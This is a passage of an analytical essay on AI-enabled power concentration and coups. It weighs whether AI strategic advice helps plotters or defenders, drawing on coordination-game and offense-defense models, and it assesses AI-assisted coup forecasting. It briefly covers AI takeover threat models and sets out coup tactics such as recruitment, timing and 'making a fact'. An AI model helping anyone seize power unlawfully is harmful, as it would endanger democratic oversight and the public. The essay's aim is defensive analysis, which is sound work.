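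*The polarity problem*, a draft essay, makes a similar comparison for AI systems that seek power for themselves. It says one might expect a single system to dominate if the first gains power quickly compared with the lag before the second appears, but adds that this leaves unclear how many other quantities matter and how they affect the odds. The inequality above has the same weakness, because the length of the process depends on how hard the other side resists. A coalition that expects its own adviser in July can gain from a lawsuit it is sure to lose, as long as the case lasts until then.

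A temporary lead could also tempt people who had no plan to seize power. Forethought suspects that many people who could seize power are opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. If so, the period just after a big jump in capability would be dangerous even in a country where nobody had been plotting.

### Rivals who combine

One objection is that a leader who pulls ahead gives everyone else a reason to unite. International relations scholars use the term "balancing" for states allying against a neighbour that has grown too strong. Parties, courts and generals can unite against a leader within a country in much the same way.

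The ratio form of the contest success function shows when unity among rivals matters. Suppose that the president and three rival parties each have a strength of 1, and that an adviser quadruples his. If the exponent m is 1, he wins 4/7 of the time, or 57%, whether or not his rivals join forces. If m is 2, he wins 84% of the time against three separate rivals but only 64% against a united bloc. If one of the three parties then accepts a couple of ministries in return for staying out, his chance rises to 80%. Unity therefore helps the rivals most in contests where the stronger side nearly always wins, and the president gains most from splitting the bloc in those same contests.

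The same arithmetic roughly defines a "large" lead. An adviser that multiplies the president's strength by four makes him as strong as a bloc of four parties. If it multiplied his strength by twenty, no realistic alliance within the republic could match him. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* observes that much thinking about AI policy makes a similar assumption, that an actor with sufficiently advanced AI could disempower all its opponents. No one has measured how much AI advice multiplies political strength.

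In an 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi points out to Rose Hadshar that almost nobody wants a handful of people to hold extreme power, not even most of the people who are powerful today. She asks why this vast majority would not win. Hadshar gives two main reasons. Events might move too fast for institutions to respond, since checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. People might also fail to understand what was happening because change was rapid, only the powerful had the best tools for making sense of it, or the powerful were deliberately spreading confusion.

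She adds that people who feared a war or had just lost their jobs might pay little attention to who controlled the best models. It would also be hard to find out who had those models, who had the most computing power, or what large companies and governments were agreeing in private, so an observer might be unable to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power. Some potential opponents might sell their support. If owners of capital were becoming far richer than they are today, a leader could offer them a great deal to stand aside.

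Hadshar supports this by analogy. Everyone has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe from AI, she argues, yet elites are divided about it and put too few resources into preventing it. This is fair evidence that shared interests do not guarantee joint action, but weaker evidence about a domestic struggle for power, where a rival politician could lose his own office and so has a strong reason to pay attention. In Seoul, citizens and lawmakers from both sides acted together against President Yoon within hours, though it helped that the soldiers at the parliament building were impossible to overlook.

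Her reasons also apply to different kinds of struggle. A two-month seizure of power could move faster than the opposition, but it would leave little time to confuse or distract the public, and Hadshar says that informational effects matter less when events move fast. Over three years, such a campaign would have time to work, but journalists and rival parties would also have time to notice a pattern. An adviser might recommend a slow plan in which no single step was alarming enough to unite the opposition. The president would then have to keep his lead for years, or at least until he had taken the important steps.

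### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody seized it. In the interview she describes a country like the United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, as they do now, but they increasingly leave this to AI systems run by large technology companies, and these systems favour candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job any more, so whoever promises the best state handouts wins elections. People are getting richer and are happy to go along with this. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

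In Hadshar's scenario, better strategy is one of several causes of an organisation's rise to political power. She compares an organisation with much better AI to a company that suddenly has ten or a hundred times as many workers. It can analyse events more deeply than its competitors and make better strategic moves. She imagines it using this strength to turn public opinion against its opponents and to offer other powerful groups things they want in return for letting it carry on.

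The six-month timeline hardly limits this kind of advantage. Any particular model will lose its lead, but the people with the most money can keep buying more computing power, and governments and large companies hold data that others lack. Hadshar expects AI to make it much easier to turn wealth into better information. Today even a billionaire has to wait for human researchers to answer a complicated question. With AI, the same money could quickly buy millions of copies of a model that works faster than any human.

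The other main cause is a loss of leverage. Workers can strike, and governments need people who earn wages and pay taxes. If AI systems did nearly all the work, citizens would have much less to withhold. Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live off oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. Norway is the usual counterexample, and one explanation is that its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. Hadshar suggests that the share of state revenue that comes from oil may matter too. By her rough figures, it is about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway had both strong institutions and a smaller dependence on oil, so these cases cannot show which explanation is right. If the share is what counts, there is no reassuring precedent for democracies that come to draw nearly all their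 revenue from AI.

Qureshi doubts that AI will have such a strong effect on what people believe. She mentions research co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to persuade of falsehoods than many had feared. Hadshar replies that these are present habits, and that people will increasingly rely on AI to filter the news because they will have no other way to keep up. She agrees that AI could make it easier to check facts, and that things could turn out fine.

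She also says that if the world kept changing at its present speed, she would expect institutions to respond in time. Her scenario therefore depends on change being faster than it is now, though not on a sudden explosion in AI capability. Her colleague Davidson shares many of these concerns but puts more emphasis on deliberate seizures of power.

### Who would hold the lead

Exclusive access is hard to maintain while several companies sell similar systems. If one company advised only the president, the coalition could hire another. But competition might fail to help in several ways. Cotra points out that a company could keep its most advanced AI to itself rather than sell it to the government or anyone else. She also doubts that policy could reliably keep several companies equally capable, and notes that a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe. Forethought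 argues that senior officials could exploit their position even with several equally capable companies. Hadshar gives the example of a head of state who buys systems from many suppliers and has them all made loyal to himself.

Hadshar's example shows that competition between suppliers does not stop every abuse of AI. But the example involves loyal machines, so it is weak evidence about one-sided advice. A president could deny his opponents good advice only by controlling all the leading suppliers, as in Forethought's executive coup, or by making a private arrangement with a company whose internal models were far better than anything on sale. As long as three companies actually offer similar advisers to anyone who can pay, the objection seems right.

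In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought, 16 November 2026), Stefan Torges estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The routes in which a company's leader acts alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

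The same balancing argument helps explain why Torges worries more about an alliance between a president and a company. The government is the most likely obstacle to an ambitious company, and the alliance removes it. His figures are one researcher's judgement, with wide ranges. He combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. The figures also concern control over the whole future of humanity, so they don't measure how likely a president is to use an AI adviser to stay in office after losing an election.

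Companies already give some models only to selected organisations. A model that finds software flaws better than nearly any human gives its approved users a power that others lack. This falls short of exclusive access to strategic advice, because finding software flaws is a different skill from splitting a coalition. A group of firms with separate interests is also harder to turn into a faction than one president's staff. Still, the exclusive-access argument has no sharp line between cautious release and dangerous concentration, and the early stages of both could look the same from outside. Forethought itself recommends that developers share powerful hacking capabilities first with the people who protect critical systems.

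A more basic objection is that seizing power takes more than advice. Steckler (2026) argues this about the military in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He is writing about AI systems that turn against humans, but a human trying to take over a country with automated forces would face many of the same obstacles. The United States has more than two million troops, and people operate most of their equipment, which is usually under physical guard and disconnected from the internet. The military is also slow to adopt even useful changes. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but he thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them, and he expects the world to grow more alert to the danger in the meantime.

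Forethought suggests that an AI adviser could help a leader get what he lacks, for example by showing him how to persuade the armed forces to adopt AI systems that are loyal to him. He would not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. According to Torges's *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), one illegal order cannot cause a catastrophe in today's armed forces, because officers and soldiers are expected to use their own judgement in a few extreme circumstances. If autonomous systems replaced them, control could shift towards a single point at the top. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar says slow procurement makes her more worried, because an army that had adopted little AI would have little practice in vetting it if a crisis forced it to adopt AI quickly.

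These replies make a military route more plausible, but they also make it longer. Steckler's examples of slow change took decades, and Hadshar estimates that even the Manhattan Project, her example of fast military development, took four or five years. A leader who first had to automate part of his army would need to stay ahead for about that long, unless a war shortened the process. A president with a six-month lead would have to rely on the soldiers he already had, who could still refuse orders.

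## Whether plotters or defenders gain more from better advice

Singh argues in *Seizing power* that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, based on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. If so, an adviser could help plotters look like the winners, or help a government expose their bluff.

### Coups as coordination games

Singh calls a coup a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the common views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger force wins, or as a violent sort of election, which the more popular side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little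 to do with which side they chose. They were thinking of their own interests and their soldiers' safety.

Suppose two undecided colonels each command a garrison near the capital, and both would rather keep the present government. In each cell of the table, the first number is Colonel A's payoff and the second is Colonel B's.

| | B stays loyal | B joins the plot |
|---|---|---|
| A stays loyal | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
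| A joins the plot | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If one colonel joins the plot and the other stays loyal, their soldiers may have to fight each other, and neither colonel gains anything. The table therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both stay loyal and one in which both join, because a colonel who switched alone would get zero. Let q be the probability that A assigns to B joining. A's expected payoff is 2q if he joins and 3(1 − q) if he stays loyal, so he joins if q is above 60%, even though he prefers the government.

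The plotters can therefore try to change what A expects B to do, without changing A's politics. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. On AXRP, Davidson describes one tactic from the book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Each commander thinks the others may have agreed, so nobody objects, and the silence makes the claim more believable.

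Critics accept much of this but think Singh gives too little weight to conviction. Orbach points to the plot against Hitler in July 1944, when the conspirators assured officers that the whole army had joined them. Once it was clear that Hitler had survived, the claim sounded absurd, because both sides assumed that German soldiers would follow nobody else while he lived. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered it to crush them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a case from Singh's own research. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the message, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Coordination seems to explain the behaviour of undecided soldiers better than that of committed ones, and a good adviser would have to tell the two apart.

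### When the undecided have advisers too

Even if both colonels had excellent advisers, both outcomes would still be possible. Economists partly solve this problem with a model called a global game. In it, each officer has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the government's strength and knows that other officers' estimates differ from his. Under suitable conditions, this small uncertainty leaves only one possible outcome.

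*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a model of this kind to coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. In its simplest version, where everyone's estimate is almost exact, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants it needs is no more than b/(1 + b), where b is what a participant gains from a successful coup divided by what he loses in a failed one. A coup can therefore succeed when it needs up to half of the potential participants if the gain equals the loss, and up to three quarters if the gain is three times the loss. Near-perfect information does not in itself favour either side, though a government's adviser might suggest ways to lower b, such as an amnesty for plotters who change sides early.

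Baker and colleagues also estimate how history would have differed if information had been moderately more reliable. Across 398 country-years with coups, the number of successes rises only from 173 to 173.4. Coordination errors, meaning broad attempts that fail or narrow ones that succeed, drop by about half, but the data contain only three such errors, so the evidence for this drop is weak. The researchers also assume that information has no effect on whether anyone attempts a coup, so their model cannot show whether better-advised officers would plot more often.

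Information has a larger role in the theoretical model in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011), where a regime distorts what its opponents know. More reliable information reduces the regime's chance of survival, and the effect is twice that of an equal percentage increase in the quantity of information. Accurate advisers would thus hurt a government that survives by looking stronger than it is, but they could save one with more support than is visible. Davidson explains that a minority can prevail over a loyal majority because the majority do not know that they agree with one another. Officers with good, independent advice would be harder to fool about whether others agree with them.

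### From recruitment to the first broadcast

Plotters have to stay hidden while they recruit. If each officer they approach has a 5% chance of informing on them, approaching ten gives a 40% chance of exposure. An AI adviser that picked recruits well enough to cut the 5% to 2% would lower the risk to 18%, and it could replace some of the human planners who might talk. The government's adviser can look for signs of a plot, although false alarms also do harm. Plotters probably gain more from advice at the planning stage, but the government's prospects improve with each new recruit because it has one more person to watch or win over.

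Keeping a plot small is safe, but small plots rarely succeed. In the data that Baker and colleagues use, none of the 198 narrow, conspiratorial attempts succeeded, while 71 of the 82 with broad participation did. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because a plot that collapses before it can attract support is likely to be counted as conspiratorial.

Plotters also choose when to act, so the government has to be ready all the time. The Lowy Institute's *Very Turkish coup* credits the officers who tried to overthrow Erdoğan in July 2016 with a sense of timing, since they began after working hours while he was on holiday. Better advice on timing therefore mostly helps plotters. But a government that finds part of a plot can force the remaining plotters to act at a bad time. According to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*, the government was about to issue arrest warrants for soldiers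 it suspected, who had to act that night or face detention in the morning.

The number of targets usually favours a government's defenders. Plotters may have to detain the president, take over the broadcasters, hold the airport and keep several garrisons quiet, all within hours. If a plan has five independent steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole plan works 33% of the time. If the plotters' adviser raised each step to 95%, the whole plan would work 77% of the time. But the government's adviser could bring that down to 24% by cutting just one step to 30%, for example by making sure the president could always reach the public.

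Speed probably helps the defenders too. Plotters can prepare for months with ordinary staff work, but a surprised government has to improvise within hours, so fast analysis is worth more to it. The Lowy Institute observes that surprise is brief and that plotters must appear firmly in control while it lasts. In Turkey, the plotters failed to capture Erdoğan, who appeared on television through an aide's iPhone. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) describe this as the first time a Turkish civilian government used its mass following to stop a coup. They add that the attempt was weak from the start because midlevel officers led it. Advice cannot give such officers the authority of generals, and Singh finds that coups led from the top of the army succeed more often.

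Advice on what to say publicly could help either side. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh says that a coup has to appear inevitable. He faults the Turkish plotters for having a newscaster read an anonymous statement, because a general who shows his face is more believable when he is risking his life on the result. King Juan Carlos used the same logic when he appeared on television in uniform to oppose the Spanish coup of 1981. An adviser can write a flawless speech for either side, but that side still needs a general who is willing to deliver it.

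False claims can still work, as they did in Moscow in 1991. By Singh's account, Boris Yeltsin's side was much weaker than the junta but persuaded everyone, including the junta, that the army was deserting it. Advisers for the undecided would make such a bluff harder, but might not defeat it. Singh remarks that Twitter spreads information privately, while a broadcast also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it. Private advice, like Twitter, doesn't create that shared knowledge. A colonel may learn from his adviser that the plotters' broadcast is false without knowing whether other colonels have learned it too. One adviser speaking openly to the whole officer corps could change that.

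Public events can fill the same role. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* presents a model in which protests show members of the elite that others are dissatisfied too, and finds that they "overreact" because the signal is public. Public signals can also help a government. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, argues that once a regime has survived an attempt, every officer knows that it is fairly strong, and each may hold back because he expects the others to. Advice that helps defeat one plot might therefore discourage the next.

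### How attack and defence scale

The balance between plotters and defenders could shift if both sides' advisers keep improving. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines whether attackers or defenders benefit when both sides invest more, in conflicts involving armies and hackers. It treats a more efficient tool as equivalent to more investment, so its models can also represent better advice.

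In their software model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The expected number that the attacker can still use is:

S = A × (1 − D/N)

If there are ten flaws and an attacker and a defender each find two, the attacker has 1.6 left to use on average. That number peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five and falls to zero when each finds all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so finding more helps the attacker. Later the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker to use.

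Their invasion model behaves similarly. A defender spreads its army along a border with ten crossing points, and the attacker concentrates on a few. Breaking through takes twice the defender's local strength, and only one unit of troops fits at each point. With one unit per side, 0.8 of a unit gets through. This rises to 1.2 with two or three units per side. It falls to zero with five, because the defender then has half a unit at every point.

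Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern, in which attackers gain first and defenders later. First, a fully defended point must hold. Second, the defender must eventually be able to defend every point fully. Third, before then, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, a breach at any one point must do real damage, and an attack that breaches none must fail. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time and every missile that gets past hits, two missiles hit when ten face ten interceptors, and twenty hit when a hundred face a hundred. Enough interceptors might stop every missile, but they would probably get in one another's way first.

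### Whether the pattern carries over to politics

A legal loophole, such as the public-disorder clause in the invented republic, is the closest political match to a software flaw. Both advisers can search the same constitution, and similar advisers will tend to find the same clauses. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders benefit when both sides discover the same flaws, so shared access could shorten or even remove the phase in which attackers gain.

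After finding a loophole, however, the coalition still needs a parliamentary majority to repeal the clause or a court willing to read it narrowly, whereas a programmer can patch a software flaw directly. The table extends the software formula to a constitution with ten loopholes and shows how many the president can use, on average, when the two sides search independently and equally well.

| Loopholes each side finds | Coalition can close all it finds | Coalition can close a quarter of those it finds |
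|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 |

If the coalition can close no more than half of the loopholes it finds, improving both sides' advice helps the president however good the advice already is, so there is no defensive phase.

The loyalty of officers fits the pattern even less well. A "fully defended" colonel, whom the government pays, flatters and watches as much as it likes, may still desert if he thinks everyone else is about to. Breaches do not add up in the same way either, since capturing a building may achieve nothing and a single well-timed defection may bring over the whole army.

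Garfinkel and Dafoe also deliberately leave out the advantage of striking first, which accounts for much of a coup's chance of success. Their general model has only one round. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but have not explored this in depth. Their result is a poor guide to a sudden coup, but a reasonable one where one side looks for weaknesses that the other can repair.

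### Backsliding and slow defenders

In backsliding, the incumbent moves first, using powers he already holds. Venezuela experienced an attempted military coup and then this slower kind of takeover. Hugo Chávez's coup against the Pérez government had widespread support but failed, which Singh blames on a garbled message. Chávez was later elected president. Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of an executive coup from start to finish, because it had been a democracy for several decades and most observers regarded it as authoritarian by 2020.

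Having several possible targets favours an incumbent who is trying to take more power, because he can try one loophole, lose in court and try another. Military plotters, by contrast, need nearly every step to work on one night, and failure can mean prison or death. If an incumbent has five independent options, each with a 20% chance of working, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. One success will not give him full control, but it may make the next attempt easier, particularly if it lets him choose judges.

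The opponents of a president who is plotting to take power are slow by design. Even with a superb adviser, a judge has to wait for someone to bring a case, and a legislature has to give notice, debate and vote. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines a similar mismatch in cybersecurity, between attackers who use AI and organisations that are slow to adopt it, and notes that there are already more software flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If constitutions also have more flaws than anyone has had the capacity to exploit, they have been protected partly because no president's staff had time to try them all, and a good adviser would remove that protection.

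Secrecy matters less in backsliding because decrees and appointments are public. The incumbent still has to hide where they lead, so an adviser could help the opposition a great deal by explaining early how several minor-looking bills fit together. But judges, legislators and civil servants also have to coordinate, since each may be willing to resist only if others do. Unlike tanks in the street, a change to the judges' retirement age doesn't show them all at once that it is time to act. Defenders would gain most from advice before the crisis, while they still had the votes to close loopholes and could agree publicly on which step would make them act together.

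### The case that attackers keep the advantage

Most recent writing on whether AI favours attackers concerns computer systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the common argument that an attacker needs only one weakness, many organisations fail at basic security, and AI could carry out an attack in minutes, before human defenders can respond. The argument applies well to an incumbent searching for loopholes, but badly to a military plot, which can fail if it misses one target.

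Two models suggest that more spending on defence may not solve the problem. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) considers a firm that gives attackers another way in each time it puts AI to a new use. The extra exposure cancels out as long as the firm can expand its defences in proportion. But if each new entry point is harder to protect than the last, because attackers can concentrate their effort and the firm cannot, the risk of a breach rises. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender's early advantage can shrink as its own investment grows, because the attacker also gains by degrading the defences already in place. This directly challenges the idea that defenders win in the end. Something similar could happen in politics, where plotters could gain more by feeding a government's adviser false information the more the government relies on that adviser to judge who is loyal.

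Some experimental evidence points the other way. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests where teams attack each other's systems while keeping their own running. When a defence counted as successful only if the system also stayed available, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success rates was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two sides are equal. The contests also left out the slow repairs that a real hospital would need, and they are even less like repairing a parliament.

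Others object to asking which side a technology favours. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that no technology has a fixed balance between attack and defence, and that the result depends largely on strategy and politics. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues more narrowly that a skill's spread to weaker and cheaper models does not determine who benefits, since attack and defence may draw on different skills. Splitting a coalition and holding one together may also take different skills, and an adviser could be better at one than the other.

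The order in which people get a new model may matter as much as its abilities. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, whose title refers to an Anthropic model, argues that the disruptive routes to a coup depend on defenders being slower than attackers. If the people who maintain critical infrastructure can find and patch flaws before malicious actors get the same abilities, attackers have less opportunity. Getting the model first would help the coalition in the invented republic less, unless it also had the votes to repeal the public-disorder clause.

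## Using AI advisers to foresee and stop coup plots

Suppose that an all-party committee of the invented republic's parliament gets its own strategic adviser two years before the disputed election. The committee wants to know how someone in the military or the president's office might seize power unlawfully, and what could stop them. It would have to list the dangers, rehearse them, watch for signs, decide which warnings to believe, and prepare lawful responses, some of which depend on officers refusing an order.

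### Listing and rehearsing the dangers

An AI adviser can start by identifying the offices that command force or can suspend a law. For each office, it can work out who has the power to stop an abuse, what they would need to act, and how long they would take. A good constitutional lawyer could do this for one emergency statute, but an AI system could cover the whole legal code and the army's standing orders, and repeat the analysis whenever either changed.

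The committee can then test the list in a war game. The adviser plays whoever is trying to take power, and real clerks, court staff and officers respond at their usual speed with the powers they actually have. The table gives three possible results.

| Danger | Weakness that the game exposes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The interior minister postpones certification on a Friday evening | The constitutional court does not sit until Tuesday | A duty judge who can hear urgent cases at weekends |
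| Officers detain the president | Nobody else has clear authority to address the garrisons | A published order of succession and a second way to reach every garrison |
| The president sends troops to close parliament | Members can vote only in the chamber | A rule that lets them meet elsewhere |

In 2024, South Korea's lawmakers had to get past soldiers before they could vote down martial law.

A war game is better at finding delays than at predicting loyalty, because anyone can check the court's timetable, but a simulated colonel's behavior reflects the model's assumptions about colonels. If he stays loyal in 80 runs out of 100, the committee has learned very little about the real garrison. The list of weaknesses is also dangerous, since plotters could exploit each one until somebody repairs it. The committee would do well to publish the repairs, share the list with only a few people, and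 store it where the president's staff cannot read it.

### What coup forecasts have achieved

To watch for signs, the committee could begin with published forecasts. These use conditions such as poverty, regime type and recent coups to estimate which countries are at risk, but they do not look for particular plots. Most are based on the list kept by Powell and Thyne, which records 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful.

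Forecasters usually score such models by the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a coup than to a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) made monthly forecasts of any removal of a leader that broke a country's rules, including by revolt or assassination. *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (Predictive Heuristics, 2017) gives yearly forecasts of coup attempts only, and *How are coups measured?*, from the same site, tests a later version of those forecasts. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Political Fragility*, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data from 1970 to 2019 and tested it on the wave of coups that followed.

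| Forecast | What it predicts | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues | Irregular changes of leader, by month | 3,772 country-months | 0.84 |
| Predictive Heuristics, for 2017 | Coup attempts, by year | 2007 to 2016 | 0.81 |
| Predictive Heuristics, for 2020 | Coup attempts, by year | 2010 to 2019 | 0.81 |
| Cebotari and colleagues | Coup attempts, by year | 2020 to 2022 | 0.88 |

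These are respectable scores for ranking countries. The IMF model put nine of the ten countries that had coups among its 25 riskiest, missing only Myanmar. But the other 16 countries on that list had no coup, so a government can do little with the ranking. At the alarm level Beger and colleagues chose, their model caught only about a quarter of irregular changes of leader, and about half of its alarms fell within six months of one. In May 2014 it ranked Thailand fifth in the world, with a 6% chance of an irregular change by September, and the Thai army seized power later that month.

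Plain accuracy is a misleading measure for events this rare. Beger and colleagues' model classified 99.2% of the test months correctly, but only eight of the 3,772 months had an irregular change of leader, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 99.8% of the time.

Existing models are also weak on timing. Cebotari and colleagues do not try to predict the immediate triggers of coups, which they consider fairly random. They note that their model relies more on lasting differences between countries than on passing shocks. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, also concludes that researchers can measure the conditions for a coup but not its exact timing. It suggests comparing a country with its own past. In 2024 its model gave Haiti a coup probability of only about 0.3, but this was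 well above Haiti's usual level, and by the students' account a coup followed within weeks.

For a democracy, a bigger gap is that these models learn almost nothing about executive coups. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events from their list because the leader himself was seizing power, so a model trained on that list would have no examples of what President Yoon attempted. The LSE students' model also missed the attacks on the US Capitol in 2021 and on Brazil's government buildings in 2023. The students attribute these attacks to political rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms, which their data could not capture.

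Newer AI work has mostly studied related problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, a 2025 paper, tests how well GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 forecast conflict trends and deaths in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East between 2020 and 2024. It tests the models first on their training alone, then with recent news summaries and data. The comparison matters because a language model tested on past events may reproduce what it learned about them in training instead of forecasting. The same problem would arise if the committee tested its adviser on famous coups. Both models are also far weaker than those of late 2026.

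AI advisers' coup forecasts can also be compared with those of human forecasters. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 95 people gave a final estimate of 28% for a success within six months, and an elite army unit then took power in Madagascar. A single question cannot show whether 28% was too low. Measuring how much better an AI adviser was would require hundreds of such forecasts from it, made before the outcomes were known.

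### Why most alarms would be false

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) covers a broader set of instability events, which occurred in 11.4% of its country-years. Coup attempts occurred in only 1.2% of country-years in the 2010s. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of events and raises a false alarm in 5% of the country-years without one. About 70% of its instability alarms would be real, compared with 18% of its coup alarms, solely because coups are rarer.

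The problem gets worse when the detector has to identify the month of a plot. Suppose a plot exists in 0.3% of country-months. Out of 100,000 country-months, 300 would have a plot, and the detector would catch 270 of them. It would also raise 4,985 false alarms in the other 99,700. Only about 5% of its 5,255 alarms would be real.

The historical rate is similar. Predictive Heuristics counts 414 coup attempts since 1960 in about 9,500 country-years, which comes to 0.36% of country-months if each attempt falls in a different month. But coups have become less common, and the rate for 2010 to 2019 was about 0.1%.

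But some plots never become attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition of a coup, lists 472 successes, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026, or about one known conspiracy for every three attempts. The true number of conspiracies could be higher, because some plotters give up without anyone finding out, or lower, because governments invent plots. The last row of the table raises the recent rate by a third to include conspiracies that never became attempts. Because plots can last for months, it also assumes that each one lasts six months.

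| Basis for the rate | Country-months with a plot | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 0.3% | 5% |
| Attempts, 1960 to 2016 | 0.36% | 6% |
| Attempts, 2010 to 2019 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Recent attempts and conspiracies, six months each | 0.8% | 13% |

At the 0.1% rate, a typical country would face a real attempt about once in 83 years and a false alarm every 20 months. A government that arrested its generals at each alarm would carry out about 50 groundless purges for every real attempt. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise a false alarm in only about one in 1,100 months without an attempt, instead of one in 20.

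Even the original detector is better than three of the four published forecasts above. If 90% of plots score above the alarm level and 95% of quiet months score below it, a random plot outranks a random quiet month at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. The detector's AUC is therefore at least 0.855, and those three forecasts score lower. A strategic adviser with access to intelligence files might do much better than the forecasts, because it would look for a plot directly rather than infer the risk from infant mortality and past coups. Nobody knows how much better, and it would be hard to find out with so few real plots.

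### From a warning to a lawful reply

A single alarm is a reason to look for more evidence. Each alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a plot exists by 90/5, or 18. Starting from 0.1%, one alarm raises the probability to about 2%, a second to 24% and a third to 85%. This calculation holds only if the alarms are independent. They may all come from the same rumour, or from one officer who wants a rival's job, and a second copy of the same model reading the same file adds almost no evidence. An adviser could be very useful for tracing each report to its origin and listing other explanations for it.

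The chance that an alarm is right also depends on the country's existing coup risk. Predictive Heuristics gave Syria a 9% chance of a coup attempt in 2017, or roughly 0.75% a month. A single alarm there would have meant a 12% chance of a real plot, compared with 2% in a country with the recent average risk. Ordinary coup forecasts could therefore help a committee interpret more specific warnings, even though they cannot pinpoint when a coup will happen.

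The amount of evidence the committee needs depends on the action it is considering. If a precaution does C units of harm whether or not the plot is real, and prevents H units if it is, it is worth taking when the probability of a plot is above C/H. On a scale where a successful coup does 100 units of harm, putting a duty judge on call might do 1 unit, so a probability of 2% is enough. Arresting a popular general might do 40 units, by damaging the army and risking a reaction from his friends, so it would need a probability above 40%. It would also need a warrant, and evidence that a court would accept.

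Most of the easy precautions are lawful responses that people can prepare long before there is any sign of a coup. An AI adviser could draft a petition to the constitutional court, a resolution for parliament, a statement for broadcasters and a short explanation of which orders an officer must refuse. Human lawyers would then have months to check these drafts.

People who have to refuse unlawful orders will each look at what the others are doing, so giving them a leaflet is not enough. On AXRP, Davidson says that American military personnel are very loyal to the constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Training and public statements can strengthen that expectation. In the invented republic, the chief justice might explain on television before the election that no one may use the army to stop the count, so that officers know their colleagues have heard it too. The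 adviser could draft the explanation and answer officers' questions, but someone the officers recognise should deliver it, since plotters could put out false legal advice.

The guidance also has to reach the lower ranks. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, South Korea's military leaders readily accepted Yoon's orders, while many of the soldiers at the National Assembly hesitated. Guidance aimed only at generals would have missed those soldiers.

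Punishing those who take part in a coup attempt may affect whether officers join the next one. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that a court found Yoon guilty of insurrection in February 2026 and sentenced him to life in prison. In September, a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). An adviser can now cite these cases to tell a hesitant commander that obeying is not the safe option. But such prison terms could also make officers who have already committed themselves to a coup more determined to win.

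### What coup-proofing does

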